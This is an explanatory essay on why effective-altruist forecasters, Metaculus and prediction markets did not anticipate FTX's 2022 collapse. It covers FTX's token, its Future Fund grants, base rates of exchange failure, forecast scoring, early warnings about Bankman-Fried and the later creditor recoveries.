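# Why forecasters and prediction markets did not foresee the FTX collapse

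## FTX, its Future Fund and the forecasters around it

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange, a business where customers deposit money to trade Bitcoin and other digital currencies. Sam Bankman-Fried and Gary Wang founded it in May 2019. By early 2022 it was the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange and investors valued it at $32 billion, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX*, a teaching case from MIT's business school (Shroff and Reavis, 2024). It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing.

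The collapse was also a failure of forecasting. Bankman-Fried was one of the largest donors to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many people in and around EA practise forecasting as a skill, assigning probabilities to future events and later checking their accuracy. FTX's philanthropic fund paid for some of this work. Yet the only known public forecast of whether FTX would fail its customers, on the website Metaculus, had stood at about 2%.

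### The collapse

Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX, the exchange, and Alameda Research, its largest customer. Alameda was the older company, a trading firm that he and Tara Mac Aulay, another effective altruist, had started in November 2017. FTX created and sold a token called FTT. Holders of FTT paid lower trading fees, and FTX sometimes used its profits to buy tokens back and destroy them, so the price of FTT depended largely on confidence in FTX. Alameda owned 60% to 70% of the tokens, which made it easier for the firm to borrow, and lenders eventually lent it $9.4 billion.

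This arrangement was circular because a loss of faith in FTX would lower the price of FTT, which would weaken Alameda and give people further reason to doubt FTX. The strain began well before November 2022. The total value of cryptocurrencies dropped from $2.9 trillion in November 2021 to $926 billion in June 2022, and lenders started calling in their loans, including those to Alameda. In public, though, FTX looked like the strongest firm in the industry. It offered a $400 million credit line to BlockFi, a struggling crypto lender, and the press compared Bankman-Fried to J.P. Morgan.

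On 2 November 2022 the trade publication CoinDesk reported on a private document showing that Alameda had held $14.6 billion of assets on 30 June, much of it in FTT. CoinDesk's *Divisions in Sam Bankman-Fried's Crypto Empire Blur* acknowledged that the document might cover only part of the firm. Shroff and Reavis put the FTT share at 40%. They add that Alameda and FTX together owned roughly 90% of all FTT, so neither could sell much of it without driving the price down. Alameda could therefore never have realised the stated value in cash.

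On 6 November Changpeng Zhao, the chief executive of the rival exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell its FTT, worth about $580 million. The price of FTT fell by 80% over the next two days. Customers withdrew more than $6 billion from FTX in the 72 hours before 8 November. Bankman-Fried wrote in a tweet, which he later deleted, that FTX was fine, that it could cover all client holdings and that it did not invest client assets. FTX ran short of funds and stopped paying out withdrawals.

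On 8 November FTX agreed to sell itself to Binance, according to 6abc's *A timeline of the historic collapse of FTX*. The agreement did not bind Binance, which withdrew after looking at FTX's books. Bankman-Fried meanwhile approached investors in Silicon Valley and the Middle East with a spreadsheet that listed $9 billion of liabilities and $9.6 billion of assets, of which only about $900 million were liquid. The largest asset was $2.2 billion of a cryptocurrency called Serum, although all the Serum in circulation was worth $88 million at the time. Nobody provided the money, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

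Prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried in December with moving billions of dollars of customer funds to Alameda, which spent them on start-up investments, property, political donations and personal expenses. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, pleaded guilty and admitted writing software that made the diversion possible. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts in November 2023, according to ABA Journal's *Former crypto billionaire Samuel Bankman-Fried found guilty of fraud, conspiracy*. A judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*.

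An exchange that only holds its customers' assets can survive a run because it can return them all at once. Shroff and Reavis give the American exchange Coinbase as an example. FTX had already spent its customers' deposits, and the run exposed the shortfall. Anyone trying to forecast its failure therefore had to judge the chance of a concealed fraud as well as the company's exposure to a falling market.

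### How a market or a crowd arrives at a probability

A prediction market trades contracts that pay out if an event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an exchange fails this year and nothing if it survives. If the contract trades at 2 cents, the market's probability of failure is about 2%. A trader who thinks the chance is 10% expects to make 8 cents on each contract (10% of $1, less the 2 cents paid), so they buy, which pushes the price up. Traders affect the price in proportion to the money they bet, so one trader with good information and enough capital can move it alone.

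Metaculus users enter probabilities instead of betting, and can revise them at any time. The site combines each user's latest entry into a single figure, the community prediction. For a yes-or-no question, this is a median that gives newer entries more weight. Under the formula that Metaculus used in 2022, the site ranked entries from oldest to newest and gave the *n*th a weight proportional to *e*<sup>√*n*</sup>. On a question with 50 forecasters, the newest entry counted about eight times as much as the twenty-fifth. A median is used because it is hard for cranks to distort, but this also makes it hard for a well-informed dissenter to shift. If one of those 50 people had known that FTX's deposits were gone and entered 95%, the community prediction would have moved only slightly.

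The two systems also give people different reasons to be right. Real-money markets reward traders for finding information that others lack, but they work poorly for unlikely events. A trader who thinks 2% is too high has to put up 98 cents to win 2 cents, and a savings account can pay more over a year. The law also limits these markets. In August 2022 the US derivatives regulator revoked the authorisation of PredictIt, a political betting site, as the forecaster Nuño Sempere recounted in his *Forecasting Newsletter for November and December 2022*.

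Play money avoids most of these problems, but it does little to reward careful research or penalize wrong forecasts. On Manifold in 2022, anyone could open a market on almost anything, and users traded a currency that they could not cash out.

Metaculus rewards forecasters mainly with reputation, in the form of points and a public ranking. Its scoring rule is logarithmic. Before rescaling, a forecaster who gives an event probability *p* scores ln *p* if it happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. A forecast of 2% scores about 0.09 better than one of 10% if the event does not happen and 1.61 worse if it does, so it is the better choice only for someone who believes the chance is below about 5%. The rule gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe, but it does not compensate them for the hours that an investigation of one company would take. Cash prizes rarely do either. Sempere (2022),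 in his *Forecasting Newsletter* for February, estimated the expected winnings from a $2,000 prize draw on INFER, a platform run from the University of Maryland, at about $26 an hour, which was not enough to tempt him.

### The Future Fund and its forecasting grants

The FTX Foundation, Bankman-Fried's charitable arm, launched the Future Fund at the end of February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The Fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle give away $1 billion, according to the announcement reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022). Nick Beckstead was its chief executive. The other founding members were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill, a philosopher and one of EA's founders. Avital Balwit had joined by the summer.

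The Fund's main interests included AI safety, pandemic prevention and forecasting. Its list of project ideas, which Sempere quoted at length, described the team as "huge fans of prediction markets and forecasting tournaments". They wanted new markets with regulatory approval, forecasts ten or more years ahead, and a "superforecasting institute" where people with outstanding records could forecast for a living. In September they offered prizes for arguments that would change their probabilities about AI.

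Money went out quickly. The FTX Future Fund's first public update counted 262 grants and investments by mid-June, worth about $132 million, and Fortune (2022) gives a total of $160 million by 1 September. Most forecasting projects belonged to a category called "epistemic institutions", which had received 21 grants worth $8 million, or about 6% of the total. The update names these recipients whose work was forecasting or close to it:

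| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting | $2 million | Launch costs, including pay for a director and a team of forecasters |
| Manifold Markets | $1 million (an investment) | A play-money prediction market |
| AI Impacts | Up to $250,000 | Repeating a 2016 survey of experts on when AI will exceed human performance |
| Apollo Academic Surveys | $250,000 | Collecting the views of academic experts in many fields |
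| Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute | $200,000 | Squiggle, a programming language for estimating probabilities |
| J. Peter Scoblic | $25,000 | Questions and forecasts about nuclear war |

Without the two survey projects, this comes to about $3.2 million, or 2.4% of what the Fund had spent by then. All four forecasting awards came through a programme in which the Fund's staff gave more than 100 outsiders, called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each. The regrantors chose the projects, and staff screened each proposal for possible harms and conflicts of interest, usually approving it within 72 hours.

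Metaculus received a grant too. In October 2022 it announced a tournament, paid for by the Future Fund and with $20,000 in prizes, on how charts from Our World in Data, a website of global statistics, would change. But Metaculus's main backer was Open Philanthropy, another foundation, which gave it $5.5 million for platform development in 2022 and several million more over the next two years.

The grant records do not support the view, common in accounts of the FTX affair, that "the forecasters" were a single group backed by FTX. The Future Fund's staff were five people who worked for a charity that Bankman-Fried financed. The forecasters the Fund paid worked mostly for small organisations with their own briefs. The Swift Centre drew some of its forecasters from the financial industry, according to the EA Forum's *Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting*. They might have had useful views on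 a crypto exchange, but the Fund had hired them to study long-run global trends. Metaculus users, a large crowd of volunteers, many of them pseudonymous, produced the forecast on FTX, and no grant record shows the Fund paying any of them to do it.

The groups overlapped somewhat. Nathan Young wrote questions for Metaculus on the war in Ukraine, and the Fund mentioned him in its update among the applicants who had sent it interesting proposals. This suggests the community was small, but it doesn't show that he received a grant. Dependence on FTX might explain why an organisation with a grant kept quiet about its funder, but it doesn't explain well why an anonymous volunteer gave a low probability.

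### What forecasters hoped for and what they lost

Sempere's newsletter shows how the money looked from inside the field. He wrote in March 2022, days after the Future Fund launched, while working for the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which had a grant from the Fund by June. He noted that the Fund was moving faster than Open Philanthropy, and he hoped it would back small, nimble projects that might prove very valuable. He thought forecasting was not yet as useful as it could be and that the established approaches had mostly been tried. He worried that a donor this large would shape the whole forecasting community, and he doubted that anyone could pick good projects while spending so much so fast. He did not ask where the money came from or whether it would last.

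Sempere was alert to fraud in crypto. In the same issue he warned readers that two real-money prediction markets, Insight Prediction and Futuur, could conceivably be scams, although he was fairly sure they were not. His forecasting group had just won $20,000 on Insight Prediction by betting that Russia would invade Ukraine. When Insight Prediction's founder objected, Sempere listed his reasons: the founder had until recently been anonymous, the payment had arrived late, and crypto was known for its scams. He also pointed out that the money had come from an FTX account, which he took as a sign that Insight Prediction was doing something opaque with its users' funds. He said he could live with that but would have preferred transparency. He directed his suspicion at Insight Prediction and mentioned FTX only as the place where it kept its money. The episode also shows that a trader who won a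 real-money bet on FTX's failure might have found the winnings stuck in the exchange.

The Fund ended within days of the run. All five staff, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned together and warned that the Fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, dates the resignations to Thursday 10 November, while an American Bankruptcy Institute summary of Reuters reporting gives the 11th. Some university researchers never received the money the Fund had promised them. Others tried to pay back what they had received before a court could order them to.

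The collapse harmed charities beyond the loss of FTX's money. Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten has many readers among forecasters, wrote that FTX had asked charities what they could do with two or ten times as much money, and had told them to go ahead. FTX had also funded good projects so fast that other donors struggled to find any. Alexander had helped the FTX Foundation look for charities, without pay.

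Sempere's January 2023 newsletter had the subtitle "no FTX forecasting money ever again". In it, he called the foundation a major funder of innovative projects. He also remarked that Manifold had built its platform on $1 million, while INFER's parent organisation had received $8 million from Open Philanthropy with little change that he could see from outside. The larger platforms still had a funder after November 2022, but the experimental projects that Sempere had most wanted the Fund to support lost the donor most willing to take a risk on them.

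Those who had already received money were unsure whether they could keep it. A reader asked Metaculus if it would still pay its tournament prizes if FTX's creditors reclaimed the grant, and Metaculus promised that it would. Forty-seven forecasters also addressed the general problem in the Metaculus question *Will a grant recipient of the FTX Foundation have their grant funds frozen…*. The answer was no for the first deadline, in March 2023, and yes for the second, at the start of 2024.

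## What forecasters and markets said before and after the collapse

### The question on Metaculus

The forecast of about 2% came from a Metaculus question on whether FTX would default on an obligation to hand over its users' assets on request by the end of 2022. The question opened on 24 May 2021, when FTX was two years old, and 39 people had entered forecasts by the time it closed on 22 March 2022. The final community prediction in Metaculus' *Will FTX default on an obligation to hand over their users’ assets* (2021) was 2%, with a range of 1% to 5%. Metaculus resolved the question as yes on 14 November 2022, three days after the bankruptcy filing.

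Metaculus users answered the same question about two other large exchanges. Fifty-one forecasters gave a 5% chance in *Will Binance default on an obligation to hand over their users’ assets*, and 72 gave a 3% chance in *Will Coinbase default on an obligation to hand over their users’ assets*. FTX had the lowest figure of the three, although the differences are small and the final forecasts may date from different months. If the risks were independent, the three forecasts imply about a 10% chance that at least one exchange would default. Metaculus resolved the Binance and Coinbase questions as ambiguous and shows no score for either.

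The mean forecast on the Coinbase page was 6.9%, more than twice the median, so a minority of users must have been much more worried than the rest.

Later accounts often quote a figure for FTX below 2%. *Personal reflections on FTX* (MacAskill, 2024) gives 1.3% for March 2022, when forecasting ended. A comment in the EA Forum thread *How could we have avoided this* cites Benjamin Todd for a figure of 1% from about 40 forecasters in early 2022. Both descriptions fit this question, but neither explains why the figure differs from 2%. The same forecasts may have been combined in another way, and all three figures lie within the range of 1% to 5%.

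The date of the forecast matters more than whether the figure was 1.3% or 2%. One commenter under MacAskill's post placed the 1.3% in late 2022 and cited it as a sign that few people were worried about FTX by then, although MacAskill had given the right month. The question had closed before the summer 2022 crypto crash and more than seven months before CoinDesk's article. Nobody could revise a forecast in response to either, so the 2% is not evidence of what Metaculus users believed in October 2022.

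### How badly the forecast scored

Metaculus now grades forecasts with a baseline score, which compares them with a forecast of 50%. If an event happens, a forecast of probability *p* scores 100 × (1 + log<sub>2</sub> *p*), so a forecast of 100% scores 100, 50% scores 0, and 2% scores about −464. The community prediction on FTX scored −272, which is very poor compared with the site's median of +17 but much better than −464.

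The *Scores FAQ* explains that Metaculus averages a score over the whole time a question is open, so the final 2% counts only for the days on which it stood. A constant forecast of 7.6% would have earned the crowd's score of −272, so the crowd was probably well above 2% for much of the ten months. For example, a forecast of 10% until the end of January 2022 and 2% after that would have earned the same score. Any time before the first forecast counts as zero, which also raises the average, but this could account for the whole difference only if nobody had forecast for the first four months.

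Some decline was reasonable because each month without a default left less time for one, but that does not establish how large the decline should have been.

The page also gives a peer score of −21.7, which compares the community prediction with the forecasts of individual users. Metaculus expects this score to be positive, since a median usually beats most of the people who contribute to it. The negative score means that the geometric mean of individual users' probabilities for a default was about a quarter higher than the community prediction.

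Averaging over time can also make a correct final forecast look mediocre. In Metaculus' *Before 2023, will FTX.US default or suspend payment*, a question about FTX's American exchange, 67 forecasters ended at 99% and were right, but their baseline score was only 4.7. They may have stayed near 50% for most of the time the question was open, or they may have been confident early but scored low because Metaculus counts the time between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date as zero.

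### How often crypto exchanges fail

Comparing the 2% with the record of other exchanges is one way to judge it without hindsight. The computer scientists Tyler Moore and Nicolas Christin began collecting that record in 2013. *Beware the middleman* found that 45% of the Bitcoin exchanges founded before that year had closed. According to D Magazine, Moore and Christin put the chance that a new exchange would close within a year at 29.9%. FTX had already survived two years when the Metaculus question opened, so this rate is too high for it.

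A larger study, Mukherjee and Moore's *Cryptocurrency Exchange Closure Revisited (Again)*, gives a better starting point. It covers 822 exchanges that operated between 2010 and 2022, of which 327 closed. About 75% survived at least three years. If the risk is constant, the chance of closing within *T* years is 1 − 0.75<sup>*T*/3</sup>. That gives 14% for the 19 months between the question's opening and its deadline, and 7% for the nine months that remained when the question closed. The study includes data up to December 2022, so nobody had these exact figures at the time, but the earlier research pointed to higher probabilities.

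A forecaster who followed this base rate as it fell gradually from 14% to 7% would have scored about −224, only somewhat better than the crowd's −272. That forecaster would not have predicted the collapse either. The community prediction may not have been far from the base rate for much of the period, but the gap was larger at the end, when the base rate was 7% and the community prediction was 2%.

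A forecaster could have argued for a probability below a 7% base rate. Moore, Christin and Szurdi (2016), in *Revisiting the Risks of Bitcoin Currency Exchange Closure*, studied 80 exchanges, 38 of which closed, and found that each doubling of trading volume was associated with 12% lower odds of closing. An exchange with a thousand times the typical volume is about ten doublings larger, which would cut its odds by 72% and lower the 7% to about 2%. This extrapolates a long way from small Bitcoin exchanges, but it would not have been a foolish estimate in March 2022.

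Metaculus asked whether FTX customers would get their assets on request, not whether FTX would close. An exchange can fail to return assets without closing. After thieves took $68 million from the exchange Bitfinex in August 2016, it stayed open and spread the loss over all its users. An exchange can also shut down and return every deposit.

Moore and colleagues counted such losses separately. They define a breach as a loss of users' funds through the operators' negligence or misconduct, including hacks, lost data, confiscation by the authorities and theft by the operators. Twenty-five of their 80 exchanges had suffered a breach, and ten of those had not closed. They observed each exchange for about five years at most, so the breach rate must have been at least 6% a year, or at least 9% over 19 months and 5% over nine months.

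Size is also less reassuring for crypto exchanges. D Magazine reports that, in the 2013 study, an exchange handling 275 bitcoins a day had a 20% chance of a breach, compared with 70% for one handling 5,570. Mt. Gox was the leading Bitcoin exchange until mid-2013 and collapsed in early 2014.

The later data give the forecasters more support. Mukherjee and Moore list breaches at only 32 of their 822 exchanges, or about 4% over each exchange's entire recorded history. Their list comes from earlier academic datasets and stops in May 2021, so it probably misses some cases, but it suggests that losses had become rarer or that thieves seldom targeted small exchanges. The record therefore supports a range of estimates for the last nine months. For an exchange as large as FTX, 5% or more seems better founded than 2%, but nothing in these studies would have justified 50%.

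### What some people had written down privately

At least one person close to EA estimated a higher risk. The commenter who misdated the Metaculus forecast first recalled predicting a 10% annual risk that FTX would collapse and that its investors and the Future Fund, but not its customers, would lose everything. They corrected themselves after checking their prediction log. In November 2021 they had put the risk that customers would lose funds at 10% a year, and in March 2022 they had lowered it to 5%. They also remembered several other people putting the annual risk at 10% to 15% until late 2021.

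The table converts these estimates to the same periods, assuming a constant risk. The last row does the same for the final community prediction.

| Estimate | Event | Per year | Over 19 months | Over the last nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and Moore | An exchange closes | 9% | 14% | 7% |
| Moore and colleagues | An exchange loses users' funds | At least 6% | At least 9% | At least 5% |
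| Commenter, November 2021 | FTX loses customers' funds | 10% | 15% | 8% |
| Commenter, March 2022 | FTX loses customers' funds | 5% | 8% | 4% |
| Metaculus, March 2022 | FTX defaults on handing over assets | 2.6% | 4% | 2% |

By March 2022 the commenter was about twice as worried as the Metaculus crowd, a real but small difference. The log is also weaker evidence than the Metaculus page, because the commenter kept it private and described it only after the collapse. The commenter became less concerned because FTX had survived a fall in the crypto markets, received investment from the venture capital firm Sequoia, and passed an audit. They lost some of their savings in the bankruptcy.

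Neither forecast was about fraud. The commenter had mainly feared a hack, followed by bad investments that used up the cash needed to cover it. They did not know at the time that financial firms are supposed to keep customers' money separate, so it never occurred to them that FTX might not be doing so. The Metaculus question covered a default of any size, from any cause, so the crowd gave what actually happened a probability of at most 2%. MacAskill presumes that the same forecasters would have given a large default through misconduct a lower probability.

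### The market from October 2022

A Manifold user called mr22 may have opened a market on Bankman-Fried's guilt before the news broke. In late November 2022, Scott Alexander reviewed the site's FTX markets in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* and congratulated mr22 on starting this one on 5 October, four weeks before CoinDesk's article. By the time he wrote, 251 people had traded on it.

The question mr22 posed and the market's price before 2 November remain unknown, since Alexander's text gives neither. He compares the market with one that had an earlier deadline, and attributes that one's lower price to traders expecting slow courts, not an acquittal. This suggests that mr22 had asked about a conviction or something close to it.

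Without the market's price in October, its existence shows only that one user found the question worth asking. A price of 3% would make it a second miss, while a price of 30% would mean some traders had seen a serious danger that Metaculus users had not. The number of traders does not settle this, since most of them may have arrived after the collapse.

### Forecasts made after the news

Opinion changed quickly once the run on FTX began. On about 9 November, Nathan Young posted forecasts on the EA Forum that put the chance of serious unethical behaviour at 95%, and such behaviour was later confirmed. Prices in the markets he listed were slower to reflect the consequences. They still implied at least a 15% chance that the Future Fund, whose staff resigned within two days, would spend more than $300 million in 2023.

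Forecasters did very well on whether Bankman-Fried would be convicted. The best evidence is Metaculus' *Who if any of the FTX/Alameda top leaders will have been convicted* (2022), which opened on 20 November 2022, before prosecutors had charged him. Its 97 forecasters earned a baseline score of 29.6, the same as a steady forecast of 98% would have earned. The maximum, for a forecaster who was certain from the first day, was only about 30.5, because the jury reached its verdict on 2 November 2023 and the 26 months left until the question's scheduled end in January 2026 are counted as zero.

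The real-money prices from the end of the trial are less impressive, because traders had heard five weeks of testimony by then. According to DL News' *Bettors put odds of Sam Bankman-Fried conviction at 98%*, traders on Polymarket, a betting site that runs on cryptocurrency, gave a 98% chance of a guilty verdict on at least one charge and 61% on all seven. For comparison, DL News reports that 1,379 federal defendants were found guilty at trial in fiscal year 2022 and 290 were acquitted, an 83% conviction rate.

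On the day of the verdict, the market price for Sam Bankman-Fried's conviction on all seven charges was 59%, CoinDesk reported in *Market Sees 59% Odds Sam Bankman-Fried Is Found Guilty on All Charges* (2023). The jury convicted him on every count that evening, according to Schwartz (2023), in *FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried found guilty of all charges*. The price had correctly favored conviction, but traders had bet only $4,512 in total, so one person with a few hundred dollars might have moved it.

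Manifold's traders were less successful with timing and punishment. The market with the earlier deadline, "by 2024", stood in the 30s in late November 2022. If it was about a conviction, as Alexander's explanation suggests, the courts moved faster than its traders expected. Markets on the length of Bankman-Fried's sentence pointed to between a month and a year in jail, but the judge gave him 25 years. Alexander had been unable to make sense of those forecasts and had chosen to ignore them.

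The page for Metaculus' *How many months in prison will Sam Bankman-Fried be sentenced to* (2022) shows a median of 299 months, almost exactly 25 years, with half of the probability between 293 and 303. These figures almost certainly date from after the sentencing, since nobody could have been that precise when the question opened on 15 November 2022. They are therefore not evidence that Metaculus did better at predicting the sentence.

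Manifold user Ege Erdil opened a market, *Will substantial evidence emerge by 2025 that the FTX Future Fund team…*, on whether the team had strongly suspected fraud before November 2022. It resolved as no. Alexander had noticed in November 2022 that few traders thought the Fund was involved. The resolution fits that view, although it means only that no substantial evidence became public in time.

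### What customers got back

The forecasts about money were the worst of those made after the collapse. In late November 2022, a Manifold market on how much of their funds FTX customers would eventually recover had eight traders and stood at about 14 cents on the dollar. A similar market for FTX.US stood at 29 cents. The 14 cents was close to the figure in the spreadsheet that Bankman-Fried had shown to investors, which listed 10 cents of liquid assets per dollar owed. Traders also misjudged the legal process. In Manifold's *What will be the outcome of FTX's Chapter 11 bankruptcy case*, seven traders appear to have given liquidation a 90% chance and reorganisation 7%, but the outcome was reorganisation.

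The bankruptcy has paid far more than 14 cents on the dollar. By the end of March 2026 customers of the main exchange had received 96% of their claims and American customers 100%, according to the FTX Recovery Trust (2026). On 31 July a further payment of about $900 million brought both groups to 105%, and holders of the smallest claims to 120%, according to Unchained's *FTX to send roughly $900 million to creditors in fifth distribution*. The estate had already paid out nearly $10 billion, The Block's *FTX to distribute roughly $900 million to creditors* (2026) reported. It raised the money by clawing back assets and selling what FTX still owned. These payments don't change the answer to the Metaculus question, because customers who asked for their assets in November 2022 did not get them.

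These percentages also depend on how the bankruptcy plan values a claim. It converts each customer's holdings into dollars at November 2022 prices, when bitcoin traded near $16,000. A customer with one bitcoin on FTX therefore has a claim of about $16,000 and receives about $16,800. That buys roughly a quarter of a bitcoin if the price is $64,000 when the money arrives, and 14% of one if the price is $120,000. The Block notes that creditors have criticised the estate for not returning the assets themselves. Customers who held dollars on the exchange did better, getting back slightly more than their balance after more than three years.

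## Why suspicion of FTX did not become a forecast

Several people distrusted Bankman-Fried years before FTX failed, and some of them told leading effective altruists so. To turn that distrust into a useful forecast, someone had to ask what it meant for FTX's customers, estimate a probability, publish it and get others to act on it.

### What the early warnings said

At a meeting in April 2018, four Alameda executives offered to buy Bankman-Fried out if he stepped down as chief executive. He refused, and they left along with about half of the firm's 30 employees. In a document prepared for the meeting, described in TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023), the executives accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. They wrote, "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." Around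 the same time, Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy.

Some of these complaints resemble what happened later. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, told TIME that the firm had no clear record of its trades and that Bankman-Fried treated all its money as one pool. But FTX did not exist yet, and Alameda had no customers whose deposits it could take. Prosecutors date the start of the fraud to 2019. None of the people who complained say they warned of a specific crime or foresaw a fraud on the scale of FTX's.

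Accounts of the complaints also differ. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill recalls hearing that Bankman-Fried was reckless, bad at managing conflict and inclined to double down. He does not mention lying, which TIME's sources say was a large part of what they told him. Ben West, who quit Alameda in 2018 after about three months, gives a more mixed picture in *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article* (2023). He thought Bankman-Fried was a bad chief executive, but Bankman-Fried let him warn applicants not to join, and Alameda paid him for an equity stake that nobody had put in writing. West thinks the poor accounting was the clue he should have used.

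How much such complaints should have changed a forecast depends on their likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing them at an exchange that will lose its customers' money divided by the probability of seeing them at one that won't. A forecaster who starts at 5% and thinks the ratio is 3 should move to about 14%, because the odds rise from 5:95 to 15:95. Reaching 50% would take a ratio of 19. Nobody has measured the true ratio, but founders fall out often enough that 19 seems far too high.

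Later warnings were more specific. The commenter who had privately put the risk to customers at 10% a year also knew of people who were worried about FTX's spending in 2021. These people said FTX was using up its dollars recklessly and buying large amounts of its own tokens to support the price, on top of the purchases it announced. This was much closer to what brought the company down.

The New Yorker later reported that in July 2022 someone posted a warning about Bankman-Fried in a private Slack channel for senior effective altruists. The author wrote that a government contact had been investigating him for a crime and then realised he was on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's main organisations, though he had left that board in 2019. The author added that some people thought he regularly broke laws to make money. But the author presented this as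 a risk to EA's reputation, had no data on how likely it was to get worse, and did not mention customers' deposits.

### Whether anyone asked the question

After the collapse, some effective altruists argued that their main mistake was never considering fraud at FTX a topic worth discussing, so few of them had estimated its probability at all. They saw this as a bigger mistake than estimating the probability too low.

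This is not literally true, since anyone could look up the Metaculus question's 2% forecast. But a forecaster could answer that question without thinking about fraud.

The commenter with the prediction log, for example, had mainly feared hackers. In 2023 they read an article from about 2018 on a broker that had mixed its customers' money with that of an associated trading firm. They wrote that if they had read it in 2021, they would probably have suspected FTX of doing the same. People had considered the event, but many had not considered how it would happen. The cause a forecaster has in mind affects their estimate, because someone worried about hackers will be reassured by good security, while someone worried about misuse of deposits will want to know who inside the company can move them.

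### Why people became less worried

FTX's success made the early critics look wrong. The people who left Alameda in 2018 had expected it to fail, but by 2021 its founder was a multibillionaire. One former employee wrote in 2023 that they had "just conceded epistemic defeat". MacAskill reports that during 2022 people with old grievances against Bankman-Fried advised the Future Fund, took its grants, traded on FTX or kept a significant fraction of their wealth there.

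A commenter replied that this evidence was meaningless, because staying close to FTX gave people access to its money. That is a fair point about those who took grants, but it does not explain why anyone who suspected theft would leave their savings on the exchange. It seems more likely that they had changed their minds. They mistakenly let one failed prediction discredit everything else they had believed. Alameda's growth refuted the claim that it would soon go bust, but was poor evidence that Bankman-Fried was honest, since dishonest firms can grow quickly too.

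The commenter with the prediction log had halved their estimate because of Sequoia's investment, the audit and FTX's survival when crypto prices fell. By the arithmetic above, they treated this evidence as about twice as likely for a sound exchange as for one that would lose its customers' money. The adjustment was modest, but each reason for it was weaker than it looked.

Investors have less reason to look for fraud than one might expect. Commenters under Rebecca Kagan's *Quick update on leaving the board of EV* (2024) point out that a fund loses no more when a company turns out to be fraudulent than when a competitor beats it. An investor who expects to triple their money if a company is honest, but sees a 25% chance of losing it all to fraud, still has an expected return of 2.25 times the investment. A charity that takes the company's money is hurt more by fraud than by ordinary failure,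 because fraud also exposes it to lawsuits and disgrace.

FTX's clean audits for 2021 could not show that customers' deposits were safe from insiders. The two auditors, Armanino and Prager Metis, stated in their reports that they gave no opinion on FTX's internal controls over accounting and financial reporting. Private companies do not generally have to commission such an opinion, so its absence did not prove that anything was wrong.

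Surviving a crash is also ambiguous evidence that an exchange is solvent. An exchange that secretly spends its customers' deposits can stay open through losses that would bankrupt an honest competitor, at least until customers ask for their money back.

MacAskill now thinks it would have helped much more to know how badly FTX was governed. The company had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. These facts were easier to discover than the fraud, and a forecaster who knew them would have had good reason not to give an estimate below the base rate.

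### Betting against FTT

Traders who doubted FTX did not need Metaculus, because they could short FTT by borrowing the token, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. Since the price of FTT depended heavily on confidence in FTX, it worked a little like a real-money prediction market on the company. But it was a poor source of probabilities, because it also moved with the rest of the crypto market, and FTX and Alameda had a strong incentive to support it.

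Few people bet against FTX, and Roberts and Mathews (2023) asked why in *A crypto mystery*. A fund that wants to short a stock borrows the shares from a large bank. No large bank offered this service for crypto, and the specialist brokers that did could themselves fail. Genesis, one of the best-known crypto brokers, had stopped its clients' withdrawals by the end of 2022. Chris Drose, a professional short seller, told Roberts and Mathews that he had not foreseen FTX's collapse, but that he could not have shorted a token safely even if he had.

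The main alternative was a perpetual future, a contract with no end date in which one side regularly pays the other a fee. Tom Dunleavy of the research firm Messari said that bets against a token were often expensive to hold for long. For example, if FTX had a 10% chance of collapsing within a year, and FTT would then fall by 80%, a short position would gain about 8% a year on average from that possibility. Fees above 8% a year would make the bet lose money on average, even for a trader who had the probability exactly right. The trader would also have to withstand losses from any rise in the price while waiting.

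Traders who bet against FTX also risked being unable to collect their winnings. The hedge fund Galois Capital had made money by betting against Terra, a cryptocurrency that collapsed in May 2022. When FTX failed six months later, half of Galois's capital was stuck on the exchange. A trader could avoid FTX by placing the bet through Binance, but that meant trusting another lightly regulated exchange.

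For most people with doubts about FTX, the sensible response was to withdraw their money. The commenter with the prediction log knew of some who had closely watched FTX's balance sheet and the sales of FTT, and who withdrew everything a couple of days before the collapse. This protected their money at almost no cost, but it did not tell anyone else how likely they thought a collapse was.

### Why nobody followed up

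Some people kept quiet because Bankman-Fried was powerful. An early Alameda employee told TIME that his standing in EA, and his closeness to MacAskill, discouraged people who hoped to work in the movement from criticising him. Another source said Bankman-Fried had threatened to destroy them and had told them nobody would take their word over his. West, however, had criticised him freely and knew of no retaliation. Later, the Future Fund's grants gave many more people a reason not to look too closely.

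Concern about effective altruism's image also played a part. One effective altruist had planned a public debate where they would raise Bankman-Fried's reputation for dishonesty, but some of the movement's leaders asked them not to hold it because it might reflect badly on the movement.

Fear could also have affected the Metaculus forecast indirectly, by keeping information from the volunteer forecasters. Someone who had read the 2018 document, or heard that FTX was supporting its own token, could have posted a comment under the question, but only by revealing what they had been told in confidence.

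Even people who spoke up found nobody responsible for investigating. The commenter with the prediction log told one person all their concerns and later found that this person had forgotten most of them. Another commenter took some worries to CEA's community health team, which was short of staff and dealt mainly with conflicts between people. The person who wrote the Slack message assumed that EA's public relations staff already knew. One effective altruist recalled making a prediction market and investigating a little, but not seeing what else to do with a small suspicion.

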